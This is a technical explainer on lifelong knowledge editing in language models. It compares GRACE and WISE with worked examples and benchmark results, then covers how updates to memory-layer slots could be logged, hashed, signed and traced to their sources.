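An n-gram table applies an edit whenever a particular sequence of words appears. Most finished models have no such table, so their editors need another way to tell whether an input concerns a stored edit. GRACE compares the input's hidden vector with those of inputs it has already corrected. WISE measures how much its edited weights would change the model's computation for that input. If the test is too strict, the model still gives its old wrong answer when a corrected question is reworded, and if it is too loose, the edit changes answers to unrelated questions.

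### What a lifelong editor has to get right

GRACE and WISE are lifelong editors, which correct a model repeatedly while people are using it. Hartvigsen and colleagues assume that the editor gets only the failing input and the right answer each time, because training data are often private and collecting rewordings of the input costs money. After each edit, the model should answer that input correctly, keep its earlier corrections and otherwise behave as before.

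The stream of corrections can be very long. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the changes into 506,035 questions. The models they tested could not answer about 82% of these. By comparison, GRACE's longest test had about 5,000 edits.

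Wang and colleagues score an editor on three measures after its last edit. Reliability is the share of edited questions that the model answers correctly, and generalization is the same share for rewordings. Locality, like the specificity score in the EngramEdit tests, uses unrelated questions, but it is the share for which the model's output hasn't changed. An editor that memorises each question word for word would score 1 on reliability, 0 on generalization and 1 on locality, for an average of 0.67. Published tables often give this average, which can hide an editor's failure on nearly every rewording.

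### How GRACE stores and finds an edit

GRACE wraps one layer of the model. Each entry $i$ in its codebook has a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a deferral radius $\epsilon_i$. When a hidden vector $h$ reaches the layer, GRACE finds the nearest key, $k_n$, by ordinary straight-line distance $d$. The layer then returns

$$\text{output}(h) = \begin{cases} v_n & \text{if } d(h, k_n) < \epsilon_n, \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

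where $f(h)$ is what the original layer would have returned. Only the radius of the nearest key counts. If $h$ lies outside that radius but inside the larger radius of a key further away, the original layer still answers.

To correct a mistake, GRACE runs the failing input through the model and records the vector $h$ that reaches the wrapped layer. It then measures the distance $d$ from $h$ to the nearest key and follows one of three rules, where $\epsilon_0$ is a starting radius the engineer chooses.

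| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| The codebook is empty, or $d > \epsilon_n + \epsilon_0$ | Add an entry with key $h$, a new value and radius $\epsilon_0$ |
| $d \le \epsilon_n + \epsilon_0$, and the nearest entry already gives the right answer | Widen that entry's radius to $\epsilon_n + \epsilon_0$ and add nothing |
| $d \le \epsilon_n + \epsilon_0$, and the nearest entry gives a different answer | Split: set that entry's radius to $d/2$, then add an entry with key $h$, a new value and radius $d/2$ |

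A new value starts as random numbers. GRACE replaces the layer's output with this value and trains only the value, for about 100 gradient steps, until the model gives the right answer. In models that generate text, the value replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

These rules come from the paper's algorithm. In the main text, Hartvigsen and colleagues state the first rule more loosely, as adding an entry whenever $h$ lies outside every existing radius. The difference matters for a vector just outside a radius.

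### How a conflicting edit shrinks its neighbour

Suppose each hidden vector has two numbers and the starting radius is 1. Four corrections arrive. The first two concern one singer's voice type, and the other two each concern a different singer.

| Edit | Hidden vector | Right answer | Distance to nearest key | Rule | Codebook afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | soprano | none | Add | A: key (0, 0), radius 1 |
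| 2 | (1.5, 0) | soprano | 1.5 from A | Widen | A: radius 2 |
| 3 | (0, 1.6) | tenor | 1.6 from A | Split | A: radius 0.8; B: key (0, 1.6), radius 0.8 |
| 4 | (0, −0.6) | bass | 0.6 from A | Split | A: radius 0.3; B: radius 0.8; C: key (0, −0.6), radius 0.3 |

Edit 2 rewords the first question. It lies within the combined distance of 2, so GRACE widens A's radius instead of adding an entry. The wider radius also covers the vector for edit 3, so the model wrongly outputs that a tenor is a soprano. GRACE corrects this by cutting A's radius to 0.8.

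The cut also undoes edit 2. Edit 2's vector is 1.5 from A, so the original model answers again and repeats its old mistake. Edit 2 never had its own entry, so the codebook has no record of it. Under the looser rule in the main text, it would have had its own entry and survived the cut.

A rewording that produces the vector (0.5, 0) gets the right answer after edit 3, but not after edit 4, which cuts A's radius to 0.3. When a conflicting edit lands inside an entry's radius, at distance $d$ from the entry, the new radius is $d/2$, which is less than half the old one. Ten such conflicts would leave less than a thousandth of the original radius.

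The split rule can also enlarge a small radius. If a conflicting edit then arrived 1.2 from A, on the opposite side from B and C, it would be within the combined distance of 1.3, and A's radius would grow from 0.3 to 0.6.

### What the GRACE experiments found

Hartvigsen and colleagues edited three small models. They gave T5, a question-answering model with 60 million weights, 1,000 corrections from the ZsRE question set. They corrected how BERT, a text classifier, sorted US Supreme Court cases by topic. They also edited a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights to correct 1,392 false sentences in biographies.

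| Model and measure | Text tested | Before editing | Fine-tuning | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, F1 | Edited questions | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| | Original test questions | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BERT, accuracy | Edited cases | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| | Older cases | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2, perplexity (lower is better) | Corrected sentences | 132.7 | 28.1 | 7.1 |
| | Ordinary web text | 16.0 | 1,449 | 15.8 |

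With GRACE, T5 and GPT-2 kept nearly all of their earlier performance, but BERT lost 18 points on the older court cases. The court documents cover only a few topics, so inputs that need different labels may have similar hidden vectors.

The number of entries depended on how often the right answers repeated. T5 needed 137 entries for its 1,000 corrections, and one of them handled five wordings of a question about which war Carlos W. Colby fought in. GPT-2 needed 1,341 entries for 1,392 corrections because nearly every corrected sentence was unique. Each T5 entry contains 1,537 numbers, so the 137 entries added 0.35% to the model's size.

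The T5 corrections were 200 questions in five wordings each, and the score of 0.96 covers only wordings that GRACE had already seen. For a harder test, the researchers took 1,000 questions with ten wordings each and held out a random half of the wordings. As edits accumulated, the model got better at the held-out wordings. This worked well when GRACE wrapped the second or fourth block of T5, but not the sixth.

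After each of 1,000 edits to the fourth block, they also ran all the held-out wordings through the model and recorded which codebook entry's radius, if any, each one fell into. With a starting radius of 0.1, about 60% of the held-out wordings eventually fell inside a radius, and the codebook grew to 547 entries. The model generally answered the wordings inside a radius correctly.

Larger starting radii gave smaller codebooks and covered more wordings, but entries also began to capture questions that were not true rewordings, and the model did worse on its original test. Some entries captured a steady number of wordings throughout, while the number for others varied greatly as neighbouring edits arrived. No single radius suited every entry, although the method gives every new entry the same starting radius unless there is a conflict.

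The codebook is separate from the model, which makes this kind of inspection possible and also lets an engineer delete an entry to remove its effect. Searching the codebook made T5 about 1.3 times slower, and the delay stayed the same as the codebook grew.

GRACE also corrects each answer in isolation. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' example, changing the model's answer about the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID leaves its answer about the second-to-last pandemic out of date.

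### Why rewordings miss in larger models

Wang and colleagues tested GRACE on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and found that it answered edited questions almost perfectly but failed when they were reworded. They attribute the failures to the shrinking radii around its keys. They made 15 edits in a row and, for each rewording and each unrelated question, measured the distance to the nearest key and that key's radius. The radii shrank exponentially as conflicting edits arrived, and the rewordings fell outside them. Starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 all gave the same result.

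The split rule explains why a starting radius of 500 didn't help. At that size, every new edit falls within an existing key's radius, so the first conflicting edit shrinks the radius to half the distance between the two edits. After that, a rewording triggers the stored edit only if it lies within the smaller radius of the original question.

However, the paper's main results suggest that shrinking radii are only part of the problem. After a single edit, before GRACE could have split anything, it scored 0.36 on rewordings, the same as the unedited model. So even a full-sized radius seems to have missed most rewordings.

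Wang and colleagues also offer an explanation for this. Llama 2 generates text one token at a time, and the vector at the last token of a prompt is mainly used to predict the next one, so two questions with the same meaning can have quite different last vectors. In the T5 experiments, GRACE wrapped the part of the model that reads the whole question before answering, where rewordings tend to have similar vectors. So both sets of results can be right, but most large language models are built like Llama 2.

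### How WISE routes questions to a second copy

WISE trains its edits into a side copy of one feed-forward matrix instead of storing them as separate entries. In the earlier notation, the block computes $a = \sigma(W_1 x)$ and returns $W_2 a$, or $W_2' a$ when it uses the copy, $W_2'$. In Llama 2, Wang and colleagues copy the matrix from a layer about five sixths of the way through the model, which adds 0.64% to the number of weights.

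To choose between the two matrices, WISE measures how far apart their outputs are:

$$\Delta(x) = \left\lVert (W_2' - W_2)\, a \right\rVert.$$

WISE uses the copy if $\Delta(x)$ is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 15 and $W_2' - W_2$ is the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1). An input with $a = (6, 1)$ gives the vector (18, 0.1), whose length is about 18, so WISE uses the copy. An input with $a = (0.5, 4)$ gives (1.5, 0.4), whose length is about 1.6, so WISE uses the original.

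Training has to create this gap. Besides teaching the copy the right answer to an edited question $x_e$, WISE runs an unrelated question $x_u$ and adds a penalty:

$$L_a = \max(0, \Delta(x_u) - 5) + \max(0, 20 - \Delta(x_e)) + \max(0, 10 - (\Delta(x_e) - \Delta(x_u))).$$

The penalty is zero when the unrelated question scores below 5, the edited one scores above 20, and the two scores are at least 10 apart. If they score 7 and 12, the penalty is $2 + 8 + 5 = 15$, and gradient steps push the two scores apart.

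WISE sets its threshold to the smallest $\Delta$ it has recorded for any edited question. The threshold can only fall as edits accumulate, so a single edit with a weak signal makes WISE more likely to send any unrelated question to the copy. In GRACE, a badly set radius on one entry affects only the inputs nearest to that entry.

### Masks and merging

If thousands of edits all changed the same weights, later edits would overwrite earlier ones. WISE therefore divides the edits into groups (shards). It trains a separate copy of the matrix on each shard, changing only the entries selected by that shard's random mask. By default, there are two shards and each mask covers 20% of the matrix, so the masks overlap on about 4% of it ($0.2 \times 0.2$).

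After training, WISE merges the copies in three steps, using a method called Ties-Merge:

1. For each copy, it subtracts the original matrix to get the changes, and discards the smallest ones.
2. For each number in the matrix, it decides whether the changes point mainly up or mainly down.
3. It averages the changes that point in the chosen direction, drops the others, and adds the result to the original matrix.

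Suppose one shard raised a number by 0.3 and the other lowered it by 0.1. The merged copy raises it by 0.3, and the second shard's edits lose that part of their training.

Reliability depends heavily on the merging method. After 100 edits, it was 0.85 with Ties-Merge and 0.63 with a plain average of the two copies. Some overlap between the masks also helped. With five shards and 1,000 edits, reliability was 0.73 with some overlap and 0.64 with none. Wang and colleagues think the shared numbers keep the copies compatible.

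### WISE's results as edits accumulate

These scores are for Llama 2 on ZsRE. Locality was 1.00 for both editors throughout.

| Edits | GRACE, reliability | GRACE, generalization | WISE, reliability | WISE, generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

WISE handles rewordings far better than GRACE, but after 1,000 edits it got nearly a quarter of the edited questions wrong, compared with 7% for GRACE. Fine-tuning with a penalty for changing important weights scored about the same as WISE on edited questions and rewordings, but its locality was only 0.08.

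WISE's perfect locality may not extend to unrelated questions of other kinds than those in the paper's test. The test uses NaturalQuestions, which the paper also describes as the irrelevant data for the editing process, and WISE trains its router to recognise irrelevant data. Without the routing penalty, locality after 1,000 edits fell to 0.72, while reliability rose to 0.84.

When a question falls outside GRACE's radius, the model gives its original answer, but WISE's mistakes are sometimes partly correct. After an edit naming Aki Kaurismäki as the designer of Lahti Town Hall, the model with WISE answered "Wime Kaurismäki". After an edit giving 1957 as the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service, it answered 1953. These answers suggest that the model only partly learned some edits or that other edits partly overwrote them.

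With 3,000 edits, WISE's average over the three measures was 0.71. Locality was still 1.00, so reliability and generalization averaged about 0.57. A second version, WISE-Retrieve, keeps several side copies and uses the one with the largest $\Delta$. It averaged 0.73 and would have reached 0.82 if it had always picked the right copy, but it did so only about 60% of the time at 3,000 edits. Training each new copy to ignore a sample of earlier edits raised this to nearly 88%.

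### Merged weights are not slots

WISE's merged copy has no separate row, key or value for each edit. For Llama 2, the copy has about 45 million weights. With the default settings, each shard can change about 9 million of them, and the merged copy can differ from the original in up to 16 million. After 1,000 edits, the same 9 million weights have been trained on about 500 edits.

This makes it very hard to trace an answer to an edit. When GRACE gives a wrong answer, an engineer can see which entry supplied it, but with WISE the engineer can see only that the router sent the input to the side copy. A log of how each edit changed the matrix during training would not match the merged copy, because later edits in the shard started from the changed values and the merge then dropped or averaged some of the changes. WISE-Retrieve narrows the search to the edits in one side copy, though it often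 picks the wrong copy.

### Other ways to store and route edits

SERAC, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores edits as text. A small model called a scope classifier estimates how likely each stored edit is to apply to a new input. If none is likely enough, the original model answers. Otherwise, a second small model reads the input with the best-matching edit and answers instead. Both small models need training on sample edits beforehand, which GRACE doesn't require.

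Larimar, which Payel Das and colleagues introduced in 2024, stores facts in a table with a fixed number of rows. An encoder turns each fact into a vector, and a direct calculation spreads it across the rows. A lookup combines the rows into one vector, which steers the text that the model generates. The model uses the table only if a separate check finds the question close enough to the stored facts.

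NeuralDB, introduced by Weizhi Fei and colleagues in 2025, is closer to GRACE. Each fact has a key, taken from the model's internal activity, and a value, a change to add to a layer's output. The editor finds the most similar key and adds its value only if the match is close enough. Fei and colleagues tested it with up to 100,000 facts.

### How GRACE and WISE do in independent tests

Most of the scores above come from a lenient test. The tester feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks whether it predicts each next token, so an early mistake can't throw off the rest. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared this with a more realistic test, in which the model generates its own answer, including where it ends, and another language model judges the result. The table gives the percentage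 of correct answers when they made one edit at a time to Llama 2, using questions it had previously got wrong. ROME edits the model's ordinary weights directly.

| Method | Edited question, lenient test | Edited question, realistic test | Rewording, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 61.1 | 56.0 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 41.1 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 12.2 |

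GRACE and WISE lost far more than the other methods. Yang and colleagues found that models edited with these two methods mostly gave the right answer and then continued with false information. WISE scored 12.1% on Llama 3 and only 2.4% on Mistral 7B.

GRACE did better on rewordings than on the questions it had corrected. Some rewordings probably fell outside the radius of any stored edit, so the original model answered them, sometimes correctly.

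Yang and colleagues also tested adding instructions before the question, as real applications often do, while keeping the rest of the lenient test unchanged. GRACE's score on Llama 3 fell from 99.8% to 41.2%, and WISE's fell from 90.8% to 83.8%. GRACE's score probably fell because the extra text moves the hidden vector outside the method's radius, even though the question is the same.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, got a very different result for GRACE on corrected questions. They tested seven methods on about 2,000 verified mistakes for each of three models, and GRACE corrected the most. The two studies cut off and judged the models' answers differently, which may explain the gap. GRACE did worse than the unedited model on other forms of the same questions, including rewordings, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. If GRACE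 had applied no stored edit to these questions, the scores would have stayed the same, so some of them probably triggered an edit and got a bad answer.

In other comparisons, GRACE also kept its edits but rarely generalized them. In *UniEdit* (2025), its performance hardly changed over long sequences of edits, but it scored nearly the same as the unedited model on related questions. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), which proposes a rival editor, reports that GRACE had the best locality after 2,000 edits but did poorly on rewordings.

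The two papers disagree about SERAC. *UniEdit* found it robust and good at generalizing, and attributes this to SERAC's training on sample edits, while the 2026 paper describes it as unsuitable for long sequences because it forgets. Some comparisons replace SERAC with Defer, a simplified version that keeps no list of edits and trains its two small networks on each correction as it arrives. Defer forgets badly (its reliability was 0.03 after 1,000 edits in Wang and colleagues' tests), so results for "SERAC" may depend on which version the researchers used.

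The most recent detailed test covers models that answer questions about medical images. In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) edited four such models many times in a row and let them write their own answers. They compared GRACE with LoRA and with BalancEdit, which is similar to GRACE but sets each radius differently.

| Test | GRACE | BalancEdit | LoRA |
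|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected question | 0.33–0.54 | 0.60–0.72 | 0.58–0.98 |
| Rewording, same image | 0.15–0.39 | 0.48–0.59 | 0.62–0.77 |
| Same finding alongside others | 0.06–0.26 | 0.22–0.31 | 0.34–0.68 |
| Different question, same image: old answer kept | 0.33–0.67 | 0.55–0.77 | 0.03–0.11 |
| Same question, unrelated image: old answer kept | 0.28–0.71 | 0.34–0.52 | 0.46–0.69 |

GRACE's locality was much worse here than on unrelated text questions, where it was nearly perfect. Doctors often ask the same question about many patients, so an unrelated case can look very similar to a stored edit. Zhu and colleagues also found that the models' hidden vectors are similar even for different parts of the body, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. A radius wide enough to cover rewordings of an edit may therefore cover unrelated cases too.

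BalancEdit sets each radius to a weighted average of two distances, one from the edited input to a rewording of it and one from the edited input to a blank image. If these are 2 and 10, and the blank image has a weight of 0.3, the radius is $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4.4$. The method gave better overall results than GRACE on all four models, but the best weight differed between models, so engineers would need to tune it for each one.

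In one case, BalancEdit corrected a model that had misread a patient's lung scan, teaching it to report consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces. Three months later the patient's lungs were healthy, but the new scan triggered the same edit and the model reported consolidation again. The unedited model had read the healthy scan correctly.

Simpler methods sometimes do better than either kind of editor. In Huang and colleagues' tests, putting the corrected fact in the prompt was the only method that clearly improved answers to other forms of the question, but the model gave way more easily when a user insisted it was wrong. Thede and colleagues, who include GRACE's first author, ran tests with half a million Wikidata questions. They found that looking facts up in an external store, or fine-tuning repeatedly and averaging the resulting models, could beat specialised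 editors even on the measures designed for editing.

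## Can every write be listed and traced to its source?

An engineer can list every write to a slot table and trace each one to its source only if logging starts before the first update. GRACE's codebook is a partial log because many edits add a separate entry, but a memory layer has no such record.

### What a write log needs to hold

Suppose a company updates a model's memory layer 1,000 times, training 500 rows for one new fact each time. For each update, it needs to record the fields below, which are listed with the tests from the start of this reference that each one is used for.

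| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Slot numbers | 53, 6111 and 498 others | Enumerable: gives the list of changes |
| Values before the update | 1,024 numbers for each row | Enumerable: shows what each row lost. Reversible: lets an engineer put it back |
| Source | Document 8812, third paragraph | Attributable: ties the change to its data |
| Method and settings | Optimiser, learning rate, selection rule, background counts | Attributable: lets a tester repeat the update. Reversible: lets an engineer redo the other updates without this one |
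| Time and order | Update 40, 3 March, 14:05 | Reversible: shows which updates built on this one |
| Approver | The engineer who signed it off | Attributable: ties the change to a person |
| Hash of the table, before and after | Two strings of 64 characters | Enumerable: shows that nothing else changed |

The hash in the last row is a short fingerprint of the whole table. It is a cryptographic hash, unlike the hashes that assign n-grams to rows, so finding two different tables with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The "after" hash of update 40 should equal the "before" hash of update 41. If someone edits the table between the two updates without logging it, the hashes won't match.

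One hash for the whole table shows that something changed but not where. A separate 32-byte hash for each row would show which rows changed, and for a million rows the hashes would take up only 32 MB.

The log should hold the old values, not the differences between old and new, because computers round their results. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and subtracting 0.004 then gives 0.996 instead of the original 1.00. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, store values for this reason when they send weight updates between computers, and the receiving copy matches the original bit for bit.

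The source field is simple if each batch covers one fact, as in Lin and colleagues' trivia task. In a mixed batch trained with plain gradient descent, the change to a row is a sum over the tokens that read it, so an engineer can add up the contributions from each document's tokens separately. If one document changes a number by −0.03 and another by +0.01, the log should record both shares, not just the total of −0.02. Two documents' changes can also cancel exactly, leaving the row the same even though both wrote to it.

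### How big the log gets

At two bytes per number, the old contents of 500 rows take up 500 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 1 MB. The slot numbers add only 2 KB. A thousand updates of this size therefore need about 1 GB, half the size of the 2 GB table of a million rows. The log doesn't need to store the new values, because they are either still in the table or recorded as the old values in the next log entry for the same row.

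This estimate depends on the number of steps and how many rows each step changes. The figures below come from the same calculation for three experiments described earlier, as if the researchers had logged every step.

| Experiment | Rows per step | Steps | Log | Memory tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, trivia facts | 500 | 1,000 | 1 GB | 2 GB |
| Lin and colleagues, Wikipedia documents | 10,000 | 1,824 | 37 GB | 2 GB |
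| Qwen, medical exam questions | 1,536 | 11,250 | 31 GB | 0.09 GB |

In the Qwen experiment, the log would be about 350 times the size of the tables. Saving one copy of the tables before training would take far less space, but the log would then have a single entry whose source is 60,000 exam questions. A company can choose something in between, such as one entry per document or per day, which determines how precisely a change can be traced later.

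The list also grows with the number of steps. According to *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, each step trains about 3% of the values in the three Qwen tables, but the whole run may train all 44 million.

### Rows that change without being selected

A log that copies its slot numbers from the training mask can miss writes, because optimisers with momentum or weight decay can change a row even when its gradient is zero. Goyal and colleagues write that setting the gradients of unselected rows to zero leaves those rows unchanged. This is true for plain gradient descent, where a row with zero gradient moves by $\eta \times 0 = 0$, but not for those optimisers.

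AdamW has both. For each number $v$ in the table, it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $s$ of the squared gradient:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad s \leftarrow 0.999\,s + 0.001\,g^2,$$

$$v \leftarrow v - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{s}} - \eta\lambda v.$$

The full version adds a tiny constant to the denominator and corrects both averages during the first steps. Momentum, the part that uses $m$, keeps a number moving in the direction of its past gradients. Weight decay, the last term, shrinks every number slightly at each step. The constants 0.9 and 0.999 are the defaults in *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, from the widely used training library PyTorch, as is a $\lambda$ of 0.01.

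Setting $g = 0$ doesn't make either term zero. Suppose a training step late in a long run selects a row for the first time, and one of the row's numbers has a gradient of 1. The mask then excludes the row from every later step.

| Step | Gradient after masking | $m$ | Movement of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row selected | 1 | 0.1 | 3.16η |
| 1 step later | 0 | 0.09 | 2.85η |
| 2 steps later | 0 | 0.081 | 2.56η |
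| 9 steps later | 0 | 0.039 | 1.23η |

The movements add up to about 32η, and only a tenth of that happens in the step for which the mask lists the row. The rest happens while the model trains on other documents. A log based on the mask would omit these changes, and a log that included them would link them to the wrong documents unless it accounted for momentum.

Weight decay affects even rows that no training step selected. The Qwen experiment used AdamW with a learning rate that fell from 0.0005 along a cosine curve. If it also used the default decay of 0.01, every number in the three tables would have shrunk by about 3% over the 11,250 steps, apart from any changes due to training. The paper describes the unselected rows as frozen for each step, but it does not give the decay setting or compare the tables before and after training.

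Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for their main results, so their mask is a correct list of the changed rows if they left momentum and weight decay off. Changes to unselected rows may also explain part of the extra forgetting they saw with AdamW, though they didn't test this.

An engineer who keeps AdamW can't rely on PyTorch to skip the unselected rows. According to the PyTorch documentation, optimisers skip a parameter that has no gradient but still take a step when the gradient is zero. PyTorch normally treats the whole memory table as a single parameter, so a gradient for one row makes the optimiser process all of them.

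PyTorch also offers SparseAdam, which updates the running averages and the parameters only where the gradient is not zero. Some other libraries' sparse versions of Adam still apply momentum to unused rows, so engineers may want to check how a particular version behaves. Copying the old values back into every row outside the mask after each step is simpler and works with any optimiser. The running averages also need resetting between updates, or momentum from update 40 will carry over into update 41.

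### Comparing the table before and after

The most reliable way to list the writes is to save a copy of the table before the update and compare it bit by bit with the table afterwards. This finds every row that changed, whatever the cause. Any changed row that is not in the mask points to a problem like the ones above.

Listing every changed weight is practical even for entire models. Miahi and Belilovsky compare each saved version of a model with the previous one, list the positions that differ and send only those positions and their new values to the computers that run the model. For a model with 7 billion weights, each update is about 140 MB instead of 14 GB.

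However, the result depends on how precisely the weights are stored. Training usually keeps a master copy with four bytes per weight, and the model runs on a copy rounded to two bytes or fewer. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many weights changed at each update of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model during reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. These results are for one training method, GRPO.

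| Number format | Share of weights that changed |
|---|---|
| Four bytes (FP32, the master copy) | 99.5% |
| Two bytes (FP16) | 2.4% |
| Two bytes (BF16) | 0.6% |
| One byte (FP8) | 0.07% |

The same training changed almost every weight in the master copy but almost none in the rounded copies. Miahi and Belilovsky explain that BF16 rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. These small changes still add up in the master copy until they are large enough to change the rounded value.

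The same thing could happen to an unselected slot. Suppose a slot value is 1.5, the learning rate is 0.0005 and weight decay is 0.01. Decay at first lowers the master copy by 0.0000075 per step. The next BF16 number below 1.5 is about 1.492, so the rounded copy stays at 1.5 until the master copy passes the midpoint, about 1.496, after around 520 steps. The rounded copy then changes during an update unrelated to the slot, after hundreds of comparisons that showed no change.

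An engineer who plans to keep training the model should compare the four-byte copies, but an auditor who wants to know why the deployed model's answers changed should compare the rounded copies, because the deployed model uses those.

Even the BF16 list is too long for a person to examine. In a model with 30 billion weights, 0.6% is about 180 million numbers. Hu and colleagues found that each update changed numbers in 94% to 95% of the model's weight arrays. Writing to 500 slots changes up to 512,000 numbers, but they fall into 500 rows that an auditor can test one at a time.

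### From an answer back to the update

A write log answers questions that start from a document. If a publisher retracts an article, an engineer can search the source field and find every slot that the article changed. Tracing a wrong answer back to a document is harder. With a memory layer, an engineer could do it in three steps:

1. Run the saved question and answer through the version of the model that produced it, and record which slots each token reads.
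2. Search the log for updates that changed those slots.
3. Remove each likely update's changes from the table, run the question again, and check whether the wrong answer disappears.

The second step can leave most updates as candidates. In Lin and colleagues' model, each token reads 128 slots, so a question and answer of 20 tokens could read 2,560. If the company's 1,000 updates each changed 500 rows scattered at random over a million, the chance that a given update changed at least one of those slots is $1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{2560} \approx 72\%$. About 720 updates would then be candidates by coincidence alone. Choosing rows by TF-IDF should reduce these coincidences, since it avoids widely used slots, but Lin and colleagues did not measure the overlap.

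The engineer can rank the candidates by how much each one changed what the model retrieved. If update $u$ changed the value of slot $i$ by $\Delta v_i^{(u)}$, and token $n$ gives that slot the softmax weight $p_{n,i}$, the update shifted the vector retrieved at that token by

$$\sum_i p_{n,i}\, \Delta v_i^{(u)}.$$

In this formula, an update that changed one slot the token barely reads has almost no effect, while the update that taught the fact should have changed dozens of slots that the token reads. The formula is exact for a single memory layer with frozen keys, as long as the log correctly divides the changes between updates. But the gate and later layers can enlarge or cancel the shift, so the formula doesn't show whether an update changed the answer.

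The third step tests that directly, as Cai and colleagues did when they switched off EngramEdit's vectors. None of the three papers on sparse memory fine-tuning reports a comparable test for individual updates.

The test can also mislead. If two documents taught the model the same wrong date, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so the engineer also has to remove likely updates in groups. Removing an update can also break an answer it didn't teach, for example because the update changed slots that help the model recognise the name in the question. To check for this, the engineer can remove other updates of similar size and see how often the answer changes.

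The first step depends on what the company saved when the model gave the answer. Storing every slot number and weight takes about 770 bytes per token. Saving the text and the table's hash takes much less space. The hash identifies which version of the model to run again, and running the saved text through that version should give the same reads, apart from small rounding differences. Both the saved questions and the old values in the write log may contain personal data, which matters when someone asks the company to erase their data.

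### Existing tools and rules

Git, the most widely used tool for recording changes to code, stores a project's history and shows what each change altered. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) extends it to model weights. It stores a new version of a weight matrix only if the matrix has changed, and it can store a sparse update as a list of positions and new values. This format would suit slot updates.

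Git-Theta reports changes matrix by matrix, so a table of a million slots would appear as one changed item. It compares matrices with a hash that ignores tiny differences, so that rounding errors don't look like edits. That could also hide the slow drift caused by weight decay.

Signing tools instead check whether someone tampered with a model after its developer released it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists every file in a model with its hash and adds a digital signature covering the whole list. Anyone can recompute the hashes and check the signature. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security.

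CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's integrity (that it has a particular hash) from claims about its provenance (what process and data produced it). The OMS signatures available in 2025 covered integrity. Maruseac and colleagues still planned to add training data sources, and CoSAI described support for signed provenance claims as a future feature. A user could therefore use a signature to confirm that a table was the one the developer released, but not to learn which documents had changed it.

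These tools could still protect a write log. CoSAI recommends hashing very large files in portions. If each portion were one row, the signed list of hashes would show which slots differ between two releases. The developer could also sign the log itself, so that any later change could be detected. The signature would prove who made an entry, but not that the engineer recorded the right source.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at release, because a malicious insider could change it before publication. NVIDIA says it signs its models just before publishing them, which protects users from later tampering but not from earlier changes inside the company. With slots, a hash after every update would shorten the unprotected period to the time between two updates.

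Sharif's individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force covers signed records of training data and signatures on each output that identify the model behind it. The output signatures would help with the first step of tracing an answer by showing which model version to run again. The proposal is a draft, not an adopted standard.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't require a list of changed weights or slots, or of the documents behind the changes. The recorded events must include those that help identify risks or substantial modifications to the system, and a knowledge update might count as a substantial modification. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them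 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

None of the three papers on sparse memory fine-tuning describes keeping a lasting write log, even for experiments. Companies that run models with memory tables may keep one privately, and file signatures wouldn't show whether they do. Starting one would take little new code, because Goyal and colleagues' software already records which slots each batch reads and which the mask selects. An engineer would mainly need to save those lists with the old values and the source.

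## Can one read what an updated slot stores?

An updated slot is only partly readable, and a readout usually needs a test of the model's behaviour to back it up. A write log can record that row 6111 changed, with its 1,024 numbers before and after, but a person can't tell from those numbers what the row now adds to an answer. Researchers read a key by collecting the texts that match it best, and a value by working out which words it makes more likely.

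### Reading a key from the texts that match it

Both methods come from research on ordinary feed-forward blocks. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each row of $W_1$ as a key $k_i$ and the matching column of $W_2$ as a value $v_i$, so that the block computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

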